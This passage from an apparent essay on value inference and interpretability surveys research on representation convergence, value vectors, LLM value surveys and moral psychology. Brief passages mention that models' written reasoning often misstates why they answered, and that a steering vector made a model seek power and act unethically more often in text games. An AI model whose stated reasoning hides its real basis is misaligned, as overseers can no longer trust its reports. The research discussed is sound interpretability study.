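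This is a good account of how people infer so much about each other's values from so little evidence, and it explains how a machine could know that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened. An observer who can make this calculation can predict her opposition and also knows part of the reason for it. But de Font-Reaulx goes too far when he says that human values are not irreducibly complex. He shows that many of our values derive from others, but not that those others are few or simple. The observer must also estimate how likely the screen is to humiliate someone, which requires understanding what humiliates people.

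The proposal also doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people pursue their ends sensibly. If we start with the contrary nurse, humiliation is worth 10 to her and the screen is worth 5, and she opposes the screen because she wants it. The structure of her values lets us extend whichever interpretation we started with, and we can extend the reversed one as easily as the true one.

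De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that depend on false beliefs. His example is someone who values smoking only because they believe it is nearly harmless. A helper could know exactly why the smoker wants cigarettes and still not know whether to buy them.

### Looking inside

Two minds that behave alike may work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that he probably can. Her call fits both explanations, but someone who read her program could see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when she expects to win or when she expects to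 lose.

This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might have nothing to do with winning. A human Alice wouldn't even have labels, so someone would have to work out what patterns of activity in her brain represent.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that research on the inner workings of AI systems should aim to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that someone will be humiliated. Finding out which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to identify these attitudes. The concept of humiliation is presumably active in both the head nurse when she decides to wait and the skilled bully when he chooses his joke, but she wants to prevent humiliation and he wants to cause it.

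Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logger", which would take a full description of an AI system's workings and list its most important attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A better version would also record the system's reasons. A log of the head nurse could then show whether she waited because of the junior's feelings or because of a rule.

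The methods available when Chalmers surveyed them in early 2025 were better at finding something like beliefs than at finding goals. For example, researchers trained a neural network on the board game Othello, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that a black tile registered as white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Researchers could train these probes because they already knew where the tiles were. To train a probe for goals, they would first need an independent way of knowing the system's goals, which is what they were trying to find out.

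Interpretationists believe that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that several incompatible interpretations may be equally good, even if we know everything about the system's internal organisation and assume that it is ideally rational. A thought log would then partly reflect choices that the interpreter made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find and defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

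How worrying this is depends on how the surviving interpretations differ. If two logs differed only as a Celsius thermometer differs from a Fahrenheit one, it would not matter which we used. The difference would be serious if one log recorded a goal of protecting people's dignity and the other a goal of destroying it.

Looking inside seems to help distinguish the three nurses in the table. A nurse who acts from habit could work from a long list of situations and responses that doesn't estimate how a colleague will feel. In a nurse who values dignity, we should find something that makes such estimates and changes her choice when they change. An observer with enough access could discover this difference even if it never showed in behaviour.

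The contrary nurse is a more puzzling case. Suppose a program scores each option, gives high scores to those that humiliate people, and always picks the lowest. We could say that it loves humiliating people and perversely avoids it, but an engineer would more naturally say that the score measures how bad each option is and the program picks the least bad. If everything else connected to the score also fits the engineer's description, including what the program learns from and what it says, then the two descriptions seem to be of the same machine. A functionalist can therefore deny that there are two possible nurses, because a state that reliably steers her away from humiliating people in all these ways just is an aversion to it. This seems to be the right answer to the philosophical puzzle, but the practical danger remains, because a helper that copied the scores and tried to maximise them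 would start humiliating people.

### Machines reading people, and people reading machines

The same problem arises when people try to infer what a machine values. A language model that always declines to write mocking messages might care about the people being mocked, follow a rule, or have learned that refusals earn good ratings. In *Real sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) criticises the method that Microsoft engineers used in a well-known study of GPT's intelligence, and argues for examining the inner workings of such systems as well as their behaviour.

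People interpreting an AI system have a great advantage over a machine interpreting a human, because they can record every number in the system and rerun it under any conditions they like. The machine has no comparable access to the human's brain. Lewis treated interpreting Karl from complete physical knowledge as an imaginary task, but Chalmers points out that it is closer to a real one with AI systems.

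People have less suitable assumptions for interpreting a language model than it has for interpreting them. A model can learn from human writing how people usually interpret one another, and those habits of interpretation suit humans. We have much less reason to think they suit the model. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers cites evidence from 2023 that this text often gives a false account of why a model answered as it did. When the head nurse explains that ridicule makes people afraid to ask for help, we assume the most likely cause of her words is concern for the juniors. A language model could write the same sentence because people who care about their juniors have written many like it.

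## Whether different systems form the same value concepts

Researchers can record what happens inside a language model as it reads about ridicule and compare this with what happens inside another system. If two systems that learned separately group the same things together, that is some evidence that they have formed the same concepts. Such comparisons are relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that very different minds will find many of the same patterns in the world.

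### Comparing two systems

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how the representations relate to one another within each network. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number may mean different things in the two networks.

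One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry of two networks' representations. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when items that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. Another measure uses only nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the few items closest to it in each network, and the score is the average fraction of items the two lists share.

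Suppose that three systems each represent four events on a ward with a single number instead of thousands:

| | Insult | Trophy for the slow nurse | Deserved award | Private thank-you | Nearest neighbours shared with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 | | |
| System B | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.87 |
| System C | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.90 |

With one number per item, the formula for CKA is

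CKA = (Σ *xy*)² / (Σ *x*² × Σ *y*²)

where *x* and *y* are an item's positions in the two systems, measured from each system's average. For A and B, this gives 60.25² / (64.75 × 64.75), or about 0.87.

By this measure, C is slightly more similar to A than B is. But A and B both place the trophy closest to the insult, while C places it closest to the deserved award. A system that grouped events as C does would probably mistake the mocking applause for praise. Two systems can therefore score high for overall geometry and still disagree about the case that matters most.

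### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal Forms. In support, they found that the better a language model was at language, the more its representations of captions resembled an image network's representations of the matching pictures.

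López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarise why different networks might form similar representations. Each new task a network has to perform rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that performs many tasks has fewer left. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, especially in larger networks. If only a few representations are both simple and useful for every task, capable networks should end up with similar ones.

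Larger networks can also look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. CKA gives unrelated networks a score well above zero when the lists of numbers are long and the items are few, and larger networks usually have longer lists. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two networks with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

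Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items in one network, so that captions no longer go with their pictures. They repeat the whole comparison many times with different shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then treat τ as zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Any result below zero counts as zero. For example, if the real score is 0.70 and τ is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.25.

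They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image networks, using 1,024 pictures and accompanying texts from Wikipedia. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, partly because chance contributes little to that measure. With ten neighbours per item, two unrelated networks would share on average only about 1% of them (10/1,023).

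Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the result casts serious doubt on global convergence but doesn't rule it out.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes the emphasis on local neighbourhoods. It points out that CKA, unlike the neighbour measure, covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. To separate these two properties, the researchers joined all the items in each network into a single tree, using the links with the shortest total length, and measured how many links two networks' trees shared. This covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of shared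 links.

For the same 204 pairs, the overlap between trees also generally rose with capability, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. The networks kept about 83% of their original score under a lenient version of this rule, about 35% under a stricter one, and less than 6% under the strictest. Scores based on nearest neighbours fell at almost the same rate. Some fall was inevitable, but the advantage of larger networks also shrank, which suggests that capable networks converge much less on distances than on which items belong together.

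The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it appears. You et al. report a correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. But the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so the two measures partly count the same thing. The tree can also miss important differences. In the ward example, all three systems have the same tree because the four events come in the same order.

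If these results carry over to value concepts, two systems might agree about clear cases of humiliation but disagree about borderline ones, where a small difference in distance determines which group an event belongs to.

### Similarity without learning

Networks can also be alike before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They also compared untrained versions of the models, whose settings were still random. The untrained models had a higher average CKA with one another than the trained ones did (0.864 against 0.612) and shared more nearest neighbours (59% against 44%).

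Language models have similar designs, and two networks of similar design may keep similar texts close together even with random settings, so a high score between two language models is poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts. Training may still create shared concepts, because trained models could be less alike overall and still agree more about what matters. The size of the gap also seems to depend on what goes into the average. Elsewhere in the study, the same trained models have a CKA of 0.897 on problems that most of them got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right.

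Similar design is a less convincing explanation when one network receives words and the other receives pictures. Comparisons between image and text networks are therefore better evidence that the similarity is learned, although they cover a narrower range of concepts.

Usama and Chang also asked whether models use the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to tell from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, which is weak evidence that the models share this information at all. When they removed the information from the models, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the test. Still, this small effect shows why we can't assume that a concept we find in a system affects what the system does. For example,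 a model might represent a remark as humiliating without that representation affecting its reply.

Models can also be compared with brains, which are built very differently. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies, most of which tried to predict people's brain activity from a model's representations of what those people were reading, hearing or watching. Several found that larger language models gave better predictions, and the reviewers interpret the evidence as a whole as supporting the Platonic hypothesis. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones whose representations were equally long lists of numbers, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study trained models further on moral reasoning or on brain recordings, and neither consistently improved the match with people's brains.

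### What a shared pattern represents

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if networks really do converge, that wouldn't settle what they represent. They draw on a puzzle from Jerry Fodor, in which an animal's brain enters a certain state when it sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the animal mistakes the horse for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that, the animal made no mistake. We can't determine from correlations alone which of the two the state represents.

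Two systems might likewise both place the trophy next to the insult, one because it represents humiliation and the other because it represents events after which a nurse goes quiet. They would classify a case where the nurse laughs along and then cries on the bus home differently, but a similarity score would show this only if the comparison included such a case.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a system uses a state for. They favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a state can acquire its content through learning, when it reliably helps the system succeed at something. A language model's states could then have content even though the model has no evolutionary history. To apply the theory, researchers would have to study particular tasks and trace how the state affects what the system does, instead of only comparing patterns.

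### Schwartz's circle of values

Comparisons of pictures and reasoning problems tell us little about value concepts in particular. To study those, researchers need a prediction about which values should be close together. Most take it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values, each of which is a broad goal:

- **self-direction**, **stimulation** and **hedonism**, which concern independence, novelty and pleasure;
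- **achievement** and **power**, which concern success and control over others;
- **security**, **conformity** and **tradition**, which concern safety, restraint and custom;
- **benevolence** and **universalism**, which concern the welfare of people close to us and of everyone.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to support each other, and opposite values tend to conflict. Someone who cares a lot about achievement, for example, is more likely to care about power than about universalism. The same circle can describe people who rank the values very differently.

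The head nurse's concern for her juniors seems closest to benevolence. Schwartz later divided the circle into 19 narrower values, including "face", which means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. Face lies between power and security, far from benevolence. On this theory, then, the wish not to be humiliated is quite separate from the wish not to humiliate others. That seems right, since a surgeon who ridicules his juniors may be very sensitive about his own reputation.

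### Finding a value inside a model

Researchers looking for the circle inside a language model first have to find each value there. They usually search for a value vector, a direction in the model's representations along which texts expressing the value lie further than texts that don't.

It is easy to find the wrong vector. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write texts that did or did not express the value of security. The texts that did were often about digital or financial security, and 22 of their 25 most frequent content words were rare in the others. A program trained to tell the two sets apart could have succeeded by detecting mentions of online banking instead of the value. A vector for humiliation might similarly detect mentions of surgeons.

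Jin and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to rewrite each text so that the characters acted on the opposite value but the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. This reduced the number of distinctive words from 22 to 8. They then trained a classifier that gives a representation *e* a probability of expressing the value:

*P*(*e*) = sigmoid(*w* · *e* + *b*)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The value vector is the direction of *w*, along which this probability rises fastest. In a version of Meta's Llama 3, the words most closely associated with the achievement vector included "perseverance", and those for hedonism included "indulge".

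Researchers can also steer a model by adding a value vector to its representations while it generates text. If the vector represents the value well, the text should express that value more strongly.

### Looking for the circle

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) searched for all ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model made by Alibaba. They had the model answer 26,334 questions that people had asked AI systems, both with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer expressed the value. In each condition, the value vector was the average representation of the answers that expressed the value minus the average of those that didn't. For each value, Han and colleagues then worked out the direction the two vectors shared.

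This gave Han and colleagues ten directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among them, so the arrangement was close to flat. A flat arrangement could be a circle, a straight line or a random scatter, so the better evidence comes from fitting the directions to Schwartz's circle. The fit accounted for about 60% to 70% of the variation at the level of four broad groups of values, and it was better than chance for the ten separate values.

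Steering suggests that the model uses these directions. On a questionnaire that Schwartz designed for people, adding a vector taken from the answers the model gave without instructions raised its score for the matching value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. Han and colleagues found the vectors using English, but the vectors also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they do not depend only on English wording.

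Part of the circle may come from how GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. If it tends to label the same answers as both benevolent and universalist, the vectors for those two values will be similar however Qwen represents them. Han and colleagues checked its labels against those of human annotators, but people might have the same tendency.

A stricter test comes from Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, published in September 2026. They used 20 values, Schwartz's 19 and one more, spaced 18° apart around the circle. If two values are *k* steps apart, the predicted similarity of their vectors is

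cos(*k* × 18°)

The predicted similarity is about 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values. Abootorabi and colleagues drew on a collection of about 26,000 examples and compared these predictions with the actual similarity of all 190 pairs of vectors.

Before Qwen3.5-9B had instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, its ordinary representations had a correlation of 0.22 with the circle's prediction. Vectors based on differences between contrasting texts had higher correlations, from 0.27 to 0.51 depending on the method. Vectors adjusted until the model gave the desired answers steered it towards the chosen value about as well, but their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12, which could easily be chance.

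Abootorabi and colleagues report that a correlation as high as 0.51 would arise by chance less than once in ten trillion times. They appear to have treated the 190 pairs as independent, although each value belongs to 19 of them, so the figure greatly overstates the certainty. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because it held when the researchers paraphrased all the texts and when they used new examples. But 0.51 is well below 1, so the circle describes only part of how these vectors are arranged.

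Different methods of finding a value in the same model also gave very different correlations, from almost zero to 0.51. Abootorabi and colleagues have good reason to prefer the methods with higher correlations. When they used vectors from those methods to steer the model towards one value, it also tended to choose answers expressing compatible values and avoid answers expressing opposed ones. Vectors tuned only to produce the desired answers had less predictable side effects. A developer who used such vectors to make a model more polite might also make it less honest without noticing.

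Larger models within a family fitted the circle better, but across families, more capable models did not always fit better. Gemma-4-31B, a strong model from Google, had a correlation of 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Instruction tuning made the fit worse. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Training meant to bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want may therefore leave its value concepts organised less like people's.

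### Which values models express

A model could relate values to one another much as people do and still express unusual priorities. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 language models. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then compared the scores.

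People's scores were widely spread, while the models' scores formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between groups using both averages and spread. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave less varied answers than any national population.

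The finding about variety is less informative than it looks, because querying one model many times is more like interviewing one person repeatedly than surveying a country, and we would expect one person's answers to vary less. The finding about distance is stronger, because about 92% of the gap came from differences between the averages. It suggests that these models do not simply reproduce the mix of values of any population whose texts they learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models stable and controllable.

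They conclude that language models have values of their own, by which they mean stable preferences that show up in judgements across many contexts. This standard is much weaker than Scheffler's, which includes emotions and treating considerations as reasons. Some of their evidence for stability is also only loosely connected with values. For example, they found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when asked to predict the emoji in a social media post, which doesn't show what either model treats as worth protecting.

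### How far agreement can take us

All these language models learned from text that people wrote, very probably including textbooks that describe Schwartz's circle, so they did not form their value concepts independently. Agreement between the models, or between a model and Schwartz's theory, is good evidence that a system without a human body or upbringing can learn from language how human values relate to one another. But it is poor evidence that a mind that had never encountered human language would form the same concepts.

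The image networks are somewhat more independent, since some of them learned from pictures without captions. But people chose what to photograph, and a photograph of the trophy ceremony would show only a nurse, a cup and colleagues clapping. A better test would use a system that had watched people for a long time without reading or hearing any language. If it grouped the ceremony with insults, that would support the idea that humiliation is a natural concept. Nobody appears to have run such a test for any value.

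Schwartz's values are also too broad to show whether a system understands a particular value. A model could place benevolence in the right part of the circle and still classify the trophy as a kind gesture.

We can learn even less from geometry about which values a system holds. Suppose we reverse System A, so that the insult is at 10, the trophy at 9, the award at 4 and the thank-you at 0. All the distances stay the same, so every event keeps its nearest neighbour and the CKA between the original and the reversed version is exactly 1. If both systems sought out events with high numbers, the original would thank people in private and the reversed version would insult them.

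Han and colleagues found something similar in steering experiments on a real model, Qwen. They tested it on text-based games that record how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. The model did both more often when they added the vector for power and less often when they added the vector for benevolence. Its training and learned concepts were the same in each case, and only the added vector differed.

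## Whether a value can be understood, or acted on, without being felt

The steering experiments on Qwen suggest that, at least in that model, having the concept of a value is distinct from acting on it. In people, feeling seems to link the two. Wincing at a joke makes the head nurse both notice that something is wrong and want to stop it. Another mind might need feeling for only one of these, or for neither.

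### What Nagel's bat implies about values

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can fully understand some facts about a creature only from a point of view similar to its own. A bat finds a moth by shrieking and detecting the echoes. If bats are conscious, there is something it is like for a bat to do this, but no human sense works similarly. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth. That tells her what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, but Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

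If Nagel is right, a mind that has never felt shame may not know what humiliation is like, however much it reads, but it could still know a great deal about it. Nagel accepted that bats probably feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. We can also work out that noise that drowns out the echoes is bad for a hunting bat, and avoid making it.

Nagel's argument does not show that feeling is needed to recognise new cases of humiliation. It gives more support to the claim that feeling is needed to understand why people mind humiliation, because much of what is bad about humiliation is how it feels. Even so, a doctor who has never felt the pain of a kidney stone knows that her patient wants morphine because the pain is terrible. The argument also has no direct bearing on motivation, since a skilled bully knows what humiliation is like and humiliates people anyway.

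### People who have never had the experience

Researchers can test claims like Watson's about appetite and dining on people who were born without a particular feeling or sense.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain feel little or no pain from injuries. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared such patients with other people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients gave similar pain ratings when they heard descriptions of painful situations, and they were about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their pain ratings were more variable and significantly lower, and they felt less aversion. Patients with more emotional empathy gave the clips higher ratings, a pattern that did not appear in the comparison group.

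If humiliation is similar, a mind without shame might recognize it well when the victim blushes or cries, but poorly when she hides her reaction, as the slow nurse does when she smiles and accepts the trophy.

In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and two colleagues, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity, while watching the clips, in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, according to The Psychologist. The comparison group showed no such correlation. The researchers suggested that the patients were making up for their inability to simulate the sensation. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who was not involved in the study, proposed that the same brain regions might explain how people feel for a dog that has hurt its tail.

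But these patients do not lack all unpleasant feelings. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition who had a full range of emotions, including painful ones. A patient who has never felt a burn may have grieved, and can use that experience to understand why a burn matters. The studies show that people can understand a particular bad feeling without having had it, but not that a mind with no feelings at all could do so.

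Blind people's knowledge of colour offers another test of whether understanding requires experience. John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn facts about colours but would not understand colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind and sighted adults differed more in the facts they knew than in their understanding. Blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they have and made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects. For example, both groups expected two natural things of the same kind to match in colour more often than two cars would.

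An earlier study by the same group suggests that blind people do more than memorise what others tell them. Twenty people born blind disagreed with sighted people most about animals' colours, the feature sighted people found easiest to describe. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from its kind and its habitat. These inferences can miss details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

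Brain scans also show considerable similarity between blind and sighted people. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large differences in how the cortex responded in the two groups to words such as "flash" and "sparkle". Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that even people blind from early in life think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

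A person can still know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes another study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when asked to sort the items into groups. Similarly, a mind that had learned about shame only from other people might answer questions about it correctly but fail to consider it when planning a meeting.

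### What language models know about feelings and sensations

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four language models. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, in versions from 2023 or soon after. Each model rated the words four times on 18 scales. Seven scales covered general features such as valence, excitement and size, six covered the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five covered movements of different body parts.

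The models were much better at the general features. GPT-4's valence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Xu and colleagues also compared each general scale with each sensory or movement scale, making 77 pairs. GPT-4 matched people better on the general scale in about 65 pairs, and Gemini in all 77.

Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers compared the models with individual raters. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general features, they found no evidence that a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

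They then compared how each model and each person arranged the words relative to one another. For the OpenAI models, the match was only slightly worse for the senses than for general features (0.13 standard deviations), but much worse for movement (1.87). For the Google models, it was more than two standard deviations worse for both.

GPT-4 was trained on pictures as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, compared with 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. This suggests that training on pictures helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

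The models' ratings were among the most accurate for valence and among the least accurate for smell and movement. The valence result is a problem for the view that only a creature with feelings can know what is good or bad for people. But the test was limited. When the researchers asked how strongly the models experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. The ratings are therefore evidence of knowledge about people, and a model can correctly rate "ridicule" as an unpleasant word without recognising the trophy as ridicule.

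Further training can improve the sensory ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly people experience words through the senses and movement. This raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. But training on questions and answers about the senses improved its ratings only slightly. A person who had just smelled a rose for the first time could presumably use the experience both to answer questions and to give ratings.

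More recent models have a similar problem with using what they know. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", as people had done in two earlier experiments. They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared how often models and people gave answers in each category for each word. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

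Chlapanis and colleagues compare that figure with correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 between groups of people. The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging over a group removes individual quirks, and one person would match the group less well. But noise can't fully explain the gap, because the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. When the researchers instead asked for ratings of how strongly 751 nouns relate to emotion, morality and 12 other dimensions, the best model reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The models seem able to identify a word's relation to emotion when asked, but they use it less readily when nobody asks. This unprompted use matters more than the ratings to someone who wants an assistant to avoid humiliating people, because a user who asks it to rank staff by error rate will seldom ask how the staff will feel.

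### Whether a moral judgement has to motivate

A mind might understand a value perfectly and still not be motivated by it. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, which a person could lack.

Externalists appeal to the amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but does not care about them. The surgeon who believes that humiliating people is bad, but feels no motivation to stop, would be an example. Internalists reply that he doesn't really believe it and means only that other people call it bad. Depression is a problem for the strictest internalists, because a severely depressed nurse may know that she ought to comfort a colleague but feel no inclination to. Smith therefore defends a weaker internalism, in which someone who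 judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is irrational in the practical sense.

Smith compares the dispute to one about colour words. In his example, a woman blind from birth wears a device that lets her feel the colours of objects on her skin, and she applies colour words as accurately as anyone else. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the words, and others that she can't have, because she lacks the experience. Both sides accept that she is accurate, so her accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Smith thinks the amoralist's accurate use of moral words is equally inconclusive. The comparison works less well given the research showing that blind people can explain and predict colours without any device. It seems natural to say that they understand colour, even if they don't know what it is like to see it.

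If internalism is true, a machine that nothing could motivate would not make moral judgements of its own. But it could still understand people's moral judgements, as an anthropologist can understand duelling without wanting to fight.

### Psychopathy and brain damage

Psychopaths look like real amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. In 1995 James Blair asked ten psychopathic patients whether various acts would still be wrong if the authorities allowed them. Most people say that hitting another child would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The patients tended to say that both would still be wrong. Blair took this to mean that they did not grasp how moral wrongs differ from breaches of convention, but patients who hope for release also have a reason to condemn everything.

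In a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive. They told the prisoners that other people had judged half of the listed acts to be morally wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners answered, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy scores did. Blair's result therefore did not hold up in a larger and better-designed test. However, a prisoner could pass the new test by predicting what other people think, and an internalist will say that this is all psychopaths can do.

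In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. The groups' judgements followed the same pattern, and all three thought it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than from a distance. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. But Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2012 that psychopathic prisoners approved of some harmful acts more often than other prisoners did, and a 2018 review of 23 studies found small correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements.

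On balance, these studies suggest that people who care very little about others can still learn most of what others count as wrong. The studies are weaker evidence against internalism. Callousness is part of the diagnosis of psychopathy, so it is unsurprising that psychopaths care less. Psychopaths may also have a little moral motivation that stronger desires outweigh, which internalists allow.

Another test case is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect emotion with decisions. Some people who suffer this damage as adults make disastrous choices and treat their families badly, yet give ordinary answers in tests of moral reasoning. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that they make moral judgements without being moved by them, and that this refutes internalism. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the tests concern imaginary people.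 A patient may say what a man in a story should do and still fail to judge that he ought to comfort his own daughter when she is crying. The patients' answers are also not entirely ordinary, since six patients with this damage in a 2007 study were unusually willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several.

Damage in infancy seems to have a different effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly, but unlike patients with later damage, they also reasoned about moral problems much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. A larger study in 2014 found that people who had suffered the damage in childhood approved more often of breaking moral rules for their own benefit, while those who had suffered it in adulthood did not.

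One explanation is that people need emotional reactions to learn values but not to remember what they learned. An adult who loses these reactions would still know that ridicule hurts, while a child who never had them would not learn this in the usual way. But patients with isolated damage of this kind are very rare, and an early injury also changes how parents, teachers and other children treat someone. Even if the explanation is right for humans, it may not apply to a language model, which learns from the writing of people who had these reactions.

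### Whether language models have anything like valence

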